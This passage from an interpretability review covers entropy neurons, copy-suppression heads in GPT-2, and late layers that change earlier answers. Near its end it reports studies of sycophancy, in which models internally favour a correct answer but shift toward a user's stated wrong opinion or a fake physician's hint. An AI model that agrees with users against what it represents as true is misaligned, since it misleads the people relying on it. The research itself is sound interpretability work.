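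The same study found that calculating a component's effect on the logits while ignoring changes in normalisation can be inaccurate. For the attention heads of the original GPT-2 Small, the average error was about half the size of the true effect. The dot products used to identify prediction neurons also ignore these changes.

There is less evidence from newer models. According to *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B have nearly the same entropy neurons before and after the training that turns them into assistants. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) also found entropy neurons in Llama 3 8B, but their output weights are unusually small, whereas those in GPT-2 are unusually large. Both studies identified the neurons by their weights. Tighidet and colleagues did not repeat the test with frozen normalisation, so it is unclear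 how strongly these neurons control confidence in Llama 3.

One study tested whether entropy neurons restrain copying from the prompt. A prompt might state that Paris is the capital of Italy and then repeat the sentence without its last word. The model could complete it with "Italy" from the prompt, "France" from its own knowledge, or some other word. Fixing the entropy neurons at their average activation changed which of these three kinds of answer the model gave in only 0.1% to 1% of cases. In Llama 3, GPT-2 and Phi-1.5, this was still a larger effect than almost any random set of neurons had. The difference was less clear in Mistral and Pythia.

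Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons play a significant role in choosing between the two sources, but the effect is tiny, as expected from the mechanism. The researchers always took the most likely token as the answer, and shrinking all the logits in Llama 3 by the same factor can't change which token is most likely. The few answers that changed must come from whatever direct effect these neurons still have on particular tokens.

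### An attention head that suppresses copying

The most complete account of a single late component is of head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers tend to predict "love" again. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) showed that this head then attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the logit for "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

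They first checked this in the weights. For 85% of the vocabulary, attending to a token puts that token among the ten whose logits the head lowers most. They then removed everything from the head's output except copy suppression and compared the damage with that of removing the head's whole direct effect, using KL divergence from the original predictions:

```
share explained  =  1 − KL(only copy suppression kept) / KL(head removed)  =  76.9%
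```

The explanation accounts for 76.9% of the direct effect of one attention head out of 144, which is an unusually high share for an explanation that covers general web text rather than one narrow task. The figure applies only to that head, not to the late layers as a whole.

Removing the head's direct effect also changed GPT-2 Small from slightly overconfident to underconfident. Unlike an entropy neuron, the head affects confidence by lowering the logits of particular tokens, so it can also change which token the model ranks highest.

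Copy suppression also explains some of the self-repair that makes ablations hard to interpret. When McDougall and colleagues deleted the heads that copy a name into the prediction, the suppressing heads had less to suppress, so the model's performance fell less than expected. In that task, this head and a similar one accounted for 39% of the repair.

McDougall and colleagues found signs of copy suppression in GPT-2 Medium and, more weakly, in Pythia. *Copying Before Suppression* (October 2026) identified the head that did most to suppress a wrongly repeated name in each of three Pythia models, and reported that suppression develops later in training than copying. The heads were in layer 8 of 12, layer 11 of 16 and layer 12 of 24, the last only halfway through its model.

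A suppressing head doesn't have to come after the copying head. In the small models studied in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), the two heads work in parallel, so the suppressing head can't be reacting to the copying head's output. Copy suppression is therefore not limited to late layers.

### When late layers override an earlier answer

If late layers only put a finished answer into words, they should not change it. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave 11 models classification prompts whose examples had wrong labels, such as "sport" for a vegetable. They used the logit lens to measure accuracy at each layer, and compared it with the accuracy when the examples were labelled correctly. The two accuracies were similar in early layers and then diverged sharply, between layers 13 and 14 of 28 in GPT-J.

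They then removed parts of GPT-J above layer 16 and measured its average accuracy over 14 datasets:

| Removed above layer 16 | After wrong examples | After correct examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| Whole layers | 47.7% | 64.0% |
| Attention heads only | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| MLPs only | 38.0% | 65.8% |

The late attention heads caused nearly all of the loss in accuracy. Removing five heads that attend to the labels of similar examples closed 39% of the gap between the model's accuracy with correct examples and with wrong ones. The effect was much weaker in GPT-NeoX, where removing the late layers raised accuracy by less than one point, which is within the margin of error.

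These late heads change the answer's content, not just its wording, since "sport" and "vegetable" are different claims. But "override" may be too strong a word. A prompt full of wrong labels makes another wrong label the most likely continuation, so the late heads may just be continuing the pattern, as the model was trained to do.

Later tests gave mixed results. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) used prompts in which a user states a wrong opinion, and tracked the log-odds of the model's answer against its opposite across the layers. The log-odds peaked before the last layer and then fell in Gemma 2 2B (from 20.1 to about 8.9) and Mistral 7B (from 6.6 to about 3.5), but in Llama 3.1 70B they kept rising until the last layer.

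The declines in the two smaller models are weaker evidence of overriding than they seem. The measure stayed positive, so on average the late layers reduced a lead without reversing it. Entropy neurons would have the same effect, because shrinking all the logits also shrinks the differences between them. A clear case of overriding requires the order of the answers to change.

*CoRect* (2026) found that in 282 of 500 cases, the correct answer ranked first at some layer but was not the final prediction. In 128 of these, it lost first place only at the last layer. To judge whether late layers do more harm than good, we would also need to know how often they replaced a wrong answer with the correct one.

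*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) studied letter counting in Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2. The models had to say whether a letter occurs once, twice or three times in a word, and scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. Yet probes could decode the count from early and middle layers. Activation patching showed that MLPs in the last two layers, and sometimes attention heads in the last layer, made the correct count less likely relative to the other two.

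Qwen and Gemma mostly answered "1" whatever the word. If their late layers always favour "1", the logit lens will show those layers suppressing the correct answer in every word with two or three occurrences, even if the layers never use the count. Patching avoids this problem, because a constant preference is the same in both runs and cancels out. But Datta and colleagues patched only prompts on which the model already favoured the correct count, so their patching results don't show that suppression causes the wrong answers.

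In other cases, the model may erase the correct answer rather than override it. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) trained probes to read the correct answer to multiple-choice questions from Gemma 2 9B's hidden states. When the prompt included a wrong hint from a "Board-Certified Physician", the probes' accuracy fell below chance, and the paper concludes that the model erases the correct answer. However, it trained the probes on states from prompts without a hint, so the answer could still be present in a form that these probes misread. Training new probes on states from prompts with the hint would test this.

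### Which of these functions concern language features

We can sort these functions by whether they change a language feature:

| Component | What it changes | Language feature? |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons for a leading space or a parenthesis | word boundaries and punctuation | yes, mostly word form |
| Neurons for years or "dog" | what the text mentions | mostly no |
| Token frequency neurons | preference for common tokens | not directly, but they could favour English |
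| Entropy neurons | how sure the model is | no |
| Copy-suppressing heads | whether an earlier word returns | usually no |
| Heads that copy wrong labels | which answer the model gives | no |

Only the first row clearly fits the idea that the last layers put a finished meaning into words. None of these components selects French over German or one script over another, but this is weak evidence that such components are rare, because most of these experiments used English text and were designed to find other things.

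It is also unclear how much of the late layers' activity these functions cover. In the best-performing Phi models, Lad and colleagues classed nearly 15% of the neurons in a layer as prediction neurons and 25% as suppression neurons. The density was five to eight times lower in GPT-2, so the total there would be about 5% to 8%. Entropy neurons made up at most 0.2% of the last layer's neurons in the models that Tighidet and colleagues studied. Most late-layer neurons in GPT-2 therefore fall outside all of these categories. However, these percentages don't measure the neurons' effect on the output, and a few neurons can have a large effect.
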